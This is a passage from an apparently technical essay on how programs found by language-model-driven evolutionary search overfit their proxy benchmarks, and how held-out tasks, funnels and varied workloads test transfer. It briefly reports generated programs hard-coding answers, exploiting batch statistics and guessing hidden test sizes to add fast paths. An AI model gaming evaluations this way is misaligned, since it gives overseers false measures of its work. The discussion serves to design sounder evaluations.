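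Cheng and colleagues also conclude that a program's length does not inherently indicate how effective it is. Across their ten problems, the search system with the shortest programs (262 lines on average) produced the best result in 9 of 20 comparisons, and the system with the longest (458 lines) did so in 8. With one of the systems, GPT-5 beat Gemini 3 on every task that needed three or more techniques, and its programs for those tasks were three to four times as long as Gemini 3's.

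They nevertheless advise filtering out very long programs. On a network problem, GPT-5's longer code contained memory errors that Gemini's shorter code did not. On another problem, with noisy measurements, a 174-line program generalised better than an 868-line one. They also recommend a penalty on lines of code to discourage hard-coded answers, but the accompanying experiment varied the test data, not the penalty. I think the advice is sensible for avoiding bugs, but there is little evidence so far that it prevents overfitting.

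### Why simpler candidates might transfer better

The case for simplicity usually goes something like this:

1. There are far fewer short programs than long ones.
2. A short program is therefore less likely to match the peculiarities of a test sample by luck.
3. Exploiting the proxy takes more code than capturing what the proxy and the target have in common.
4. The complexity measure picks up this difference.
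5. So if two candidates have the same proxy score, the simpler one will usually transfer better.

The first premise follows from counting. The second follows from the same kind of argument that bounds how far a search can inflate its score, and it fits the experiments of Bertran and colleagues, whose agents hardly overfitted and whose successful strategies could mostly be compressed into 32 tokens. But both premises are only about luck, so they support simplicity only as a protection against small or noisy test sets. Luck was probably not the main problem in the activation-function lab.

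For proxy-only skill, the argument depends on the third premise, which holds for only some exploits. A length penalty works well against a program that stores the answer to every test question, because the program has to grow with the number of questions. But reading a batch mean takes one call however large the test is. The premise can also fail because what the proxy and the target share may itself be complicated. The Claude programs with 10 to 30 features may be an example.

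The fourth premise depends on the language the candidates are written in. FISG is one of the shorter functions in the collection because Python's numerical libraries include a Fourier transform, but it would be one of the longest if the transform were written out in basic arithmetic.

A complexity penalty can make things worse where the third premise fails. Suppose two candidates have the same lab score, one because it uses a batch mean and the other because it uses a longer pointwise formula. With the penalty, the search will choose the one that uses the batch mean. Anyone who wants functions for general use should therefore restrict the interface before adding a penalty.

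## Selecting for transfer

Input restrictions and complexity penalties rely on guesses about which candidates will transfer. Researchers can also measure transfer by running candidates on tasks other than the proxy. They can use the results to check the winner after the search, to choose among a few finalists, or as part of every candidate's fitness. The more they use a transfer task to select candidates, the less informative its scores are about how the winner will do elsewhere.

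### A worked example

Suppose a search compares 2,500 candidates with a baseline. Each candidate has a general gain, which is the same on every task, and a separate gain for each task. All these gains are independent and Gaussian, with a mean of zero across candidates. The standard deviation is 1 point for the general gain and 2 points for each task-specific gain. The evaluator measures everything without error. Task A is the proxy, B is the transfer task, and C is a task that nobody has used.

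| How the searcher uses task B | Winner's average gain on B | Winner's average gain on C |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the candidate with the best score on A | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Takes the ten best on A and keeps the best of them on B | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Scores all candidates on the average of A and B | 6.1 | 2.0 |

When B is only a check, the gain on B correctly predicts the gain on C, even though the winner's gain on A is 7.8. When B helps to choose the winner, the gain on B exceeds the gain on C by 2.8 points in the second row and 4.1 in the third, because selection favours candidates with a large gain specific to B. More test examples from B would not help, since there is no measurement error to remove. B has become part of the proxy, so the searcher needs C to measure transfer.

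Selecting on B still raised the gain on C from 1.6 to 2.0. With ten tasks in the fitness, that gain would reach about 3.0, since few candidates have large task-specific gains on all ten. But adding tasks only works if they really differ. The synthetic datasets of Vitvitskyi and colleagues all shared one lab set-up, so averaging over them would not have removed an advantage that depended on that set-up.

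Researchers often combine these uses. Vitvitskyi and colleagues used their four benchmarks both to check the finished functions and to pick GELU-Sinc as the best. The EvoNorm search scored layers in three networks and then re-ranked ten finalists on ImageNet.

### Filtering finalists on larger tasks

Lion is an *optimiser*, a rule for changing a network's weights at each training step. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) found it by evolving programs from the widely used optimiser AdamW through random mutation, without a language model. They chose among the finalists in stages.

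The proxies were scaled-down versions of the target tasks, with smaller models, fewer examples and fewer steps. One chip could finish a proxy within 20 minutes, while the target tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. Each search experiment generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but ran only 20,000 to 30,000, because most of the others duplicated earlier programs.

Chen and colleagues use the term *meta-overfitting* for a search score that keeps rising while results on a larger task get worse. They tracked this on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. One run began to meta-overfit after about 15% of the search and another after about 90%, and the second reached a better result on the larger task. Across 50 runs, half meta-overfitted early, and those that did so later tended to find programs that generalised better. No fixed stopping point would have suited all these runs, so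 finding the "sweet spot" that Vitvitskyi and colleagues describe probably requires tracking a larger task in each run.

To pick the final program, Chen and colleagues collected promising candidates and tested them on a task ten times larger than the proxy. Only those that beat the baseline went on to a task 100 times larger than the proxy. A funnel like this can require fairly little extra compute. Suppose a search makes 20,000 proxy evaluations, then tests 100 programs on a task that takes ten times as much compute as the proxy, and 20 of those on one that takes 100 times as much. The two stages use as much compute as 3,000 proxy evaluations, which adds 15% to the search's total. Scoring every program on the largest task would take 100 times as much compute as scoring them all on the proxy.

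They then simplified the winner. By the end of a search, about 70% of a typical program's statements had no effect on its output. Chen and colleagues removed these, and then others whose removal made almost no difference. Apart from a standard term that shrinks the weights, what remained was

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g), then m ← 0.99m + 0.01g.

Here g is the *gradient*, which measures how quickly the error rises or falls as each weight increases, and m is a running average of past gradients. The optimiser subtracts a small multiple of u from the weights, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount.

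Lion transferred well to much larger tasks. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B/16 vision network from 75.5% with AdamW to 77.4%, averaged over three runs, although ResNet-50 gained only 0.1 points. An image generator trained with Lion reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. But on some large language and image-text datasets, the difference from AdamW was not statistically significant. Lion's advantage also shrank when batches had fewer than 64 examples or when training used heavily augmented images.

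The funnel mainly tested whether programs still worked when model size and training length increased. Small batches and altered images are different kinds of change, so it is not surprising that some of Lion's limits appeared there. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), which discusses optimisers for language models, recommends carefully validating discovered optimisers across training regimes as well as model sizes.

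### Several datasets in the fitness

*EVIL* (Berghaus, 2026) made transfer part of the fitness function. It used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to evolve short Python programs for three problems: predicting the next events in a sequence, estimating how quickly a system jumps between states, and filling gaps in time series. For each problem, a single program had to work on every dataset without retraining. Each search ran for 100 iterations, took well under an hour, and cost less than a dollar in model fees.

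Berghaus ran two versions of the event search. One scored candidates on synthetic sequences only. The other added small samples from five real datasets, including taxi journeys and Amazon reviews. These samples came from the training portions, so the usual test portions stayed unused.

Berghaus then tested both programs on MIMIC-II, a set of hospital records that neither search had used. It has 75 types of event, while the data used in the searches had at most 22. The program evolved with real data predicted the type of the next event with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for the best of five neural networks trained on MIMIC-II itself. The synthetic-only program reached 83.1%, slightly below all five networks. Both programs were less accurate on timing than the best network, with errors of 0.89 and 0.90 against 0.72.

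On the five real datasets, the two versions' results were much closer. The table gives the distance between predicted and actual sequences of five events, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Synthetic data only, one run | With real data, mean and standard deviation of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 4.39 | 4.08 ± 0.13 |
| Taobao | 9.89 | 10.28 ± 0.33 |
| Stack Overflow | 11.91 | 11.87 ± 0.15 |
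| Amazon | 11.46 | 11.36 ± 0.25 |
| Retweet | 15.58 | 15.57 ± 0.07 |

Real data clearly helped only on the taxi journeys, so a search on synthetic data alone can produce a program that transfers. Berghaus's search for jump rates used 7,200 synthetic systems and no real data. The resulting program reproduced recordings from an ion channel, a protein that switches between a few states, more closely than two neural networks did.

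Synthetic data worked here but failed for activation functions, likely in part because the synthetic sequences pose the same kind of problem as the real ones, whereas predicting polynomials has little in common with classifying photographs. The form of the programs probably matters too. The event program counts how often each type of event follows each other type in example sequences from the dataset at hand, and predicts from those counts. This works with 75 types as well as with 22. Like Turbulent, it uses statistics of other examples, but its user always supplies those examples, and the counts mean the same thing in every dataset.

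A further experiment suggests that the variety of datasets mattered less than expected. A program that Berghaus evolved on Amazon data alone scored 10.24 on Taobao and 15.57 on Retweet, about the same as programs evolved on all the datasets. The language model never saw the data directly, which may have limited how closely it could tailor a program to one dataset.

The gap-filling results also show little sign of overfitting. Berghaus used four datasets with randomly missing values in the search and held back four others. On two of the four datasets in each group, the evolved program had the lowest error of all the methods compared.

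More searching did not improve transfer. An 800-iteration run on event prediction produced 21 successive best programs, the last about 400 lines long. Validation scores improved only slightly over the run, and test results did not noticeably improve.

Berghaus also kept the starting programs, prompts and scoring functions fixed throughout the study. This is a useful precaution because a researcher who rewrites a prompt after a poor held-out result and reruns the search is also selecting on the held-out data.

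### Varied test workloads

Cheng and colleagues recommend broad test sets that include unusual cases, along with separate validation sets. In one of their tasks, the search is for a rule that decides when a job with a deadline should use *spot instances*, which are cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. When they scored candidates on a single pattern of availability, the rules did worse on new workloads. Including varied patterns reduced the problem.

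The main search on this problem scored candidates on 30% of the recorded patterns. In the final result, reported on the full set, the winning rule saved 6% more on average than the best published one. The full set includes the 30% that guided the search, so a score on the other 70% alone would have been a cleaner test.

They also varied how much feedback the language model received about each result. Costs fell by 7.7% when it received only the overall cost, by 13.0% when it also received the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it received a detailed breakdown for every pattern. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop from 13.0% to 10.2% to overfitting. There are also theoretical reasons to limit feedback, but costs fell least when the model received only the overall cost, which shows that too little information can hold back a search more than overfitting does.

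Even with varied tests, an algorithm may transfer in some respects and not in others. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) describes a search for faster ways to fit linear models to data. The search used two families of problems, one with 20,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns and the other with 30,000 equations in 2,000 unknowns. They also differed greatly in *condition number*, which measures how strongly small errors in the data can affect the solution. The required accuracy was always 10⁻⁴.

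On problems with other sizes and condition numbers, the discovered algorithm was still faster than every baseline. It also worked when the required accuracy was looser, but it failed to reach 10⁻⁶. The search had varied the problems' size and condition number but kept the required accuracy fixed. When designing tests, a searcher can therefore list what the proxy holds constant and vary those things first. In the activation-function lab, that list would include the network's depth, the length of training and the range of inputs.

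Some benchmarks now separate discovery from testing by design. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates algorithm-discovery tasks, reports separate results for the tasks used for discovery and the tasks used for testing.

### Rules for a held-out test

Gallego draws several rules for held-out tests from the audit of GPU programs. The first is that the task description should not reveal the held-out setting, as three of the cryptographic descriptions did. Instructions to write general code are a weak substitute, as the proof-protocol program showed.

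A language model can guess a hidden setting when published standards allow only a few values, so an unusual problem size is safer. In two of the physics simulations, the held-out grid widths were 192 and 1,536. The models had guessed sizes that were powers of two, and Gallego attributes the detection of two specialised programs to neither width being a power of two.

Gallego also recommends changing the data distribution, as in the task of adding points to bins. None of the models wrote a branch to detect that change, although a function that reads batch statistics could easily detect this kind of change.

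Finally, the test has to measure performance as well as correctness. A test of correctness alone would have passed all nine programs with a fast path for the measured case, because they all gave correct answers on the held-out setting. But eight of them ran slower there than the program they replaced, and the ninth was only 1% faster. For activation functions, the equivalent mistake would be to check only that a network trains without errors, without comparing its accuracy with that of a ReLU network.

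### When a specialised function is better

A failure to transfer may not be a fault for people who need a function for only one task. *Evolutionary Optimization of Deep Learning Activation Functions* supports this view. Its best CIFAR-10 function reached 72.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a different version of the network, against 71.0% for ReLU and 72.6% for the function evolved directly on that combination. The transferred function therefore kept about two-thirds of the specialised function's gain over ReLU, and the rest required a specialised search. The half-point difference is suggestive at best, since these are medians of five runs, but the researchers recommend evolving functions for each network and dataset where possible.

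In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias*, learned activation functions helped on some kinds of task but not on ordinary images. These results suggest why specialised functions could be better, since a single function for all tasks has to be a compromise if the tasks need different curves.

Specialising on one dataset does not always improve results on it, though. The event program that Berghaus evolved on Amazon data alone scored 11.16 on Amazon, well within the normal variation among programs evolved on all the datasets.

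A specialised function is the right goal when the searcher knows the task in advance, can score candidates on that task or a faithful sample of it, and expects the function to be used under the same conditions. The function should also be used enough to justify the compute needed for the search. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Deep Learning Activation Functions*, ten generations of evolution took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

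A function specialised for one task does not need to transfer to other tasks, but it still has to work on new examples of that task, so its search score is not a fair measure of its performance. The researchers scored their candidates on 5,000 images taken from the training set and never used the test images during the search.

This defence does little for the functions that failed in the AlphaEvolve search, because Vitvitskyi and colleagues wanted functions for general use, and few people need a tiny network that extrapolates random polynomials. Someone who wants networks to imitate algorithms could start from FISG, but should then score candidates on CLRS-30 itself and hold back some of its algorithms for the final test.
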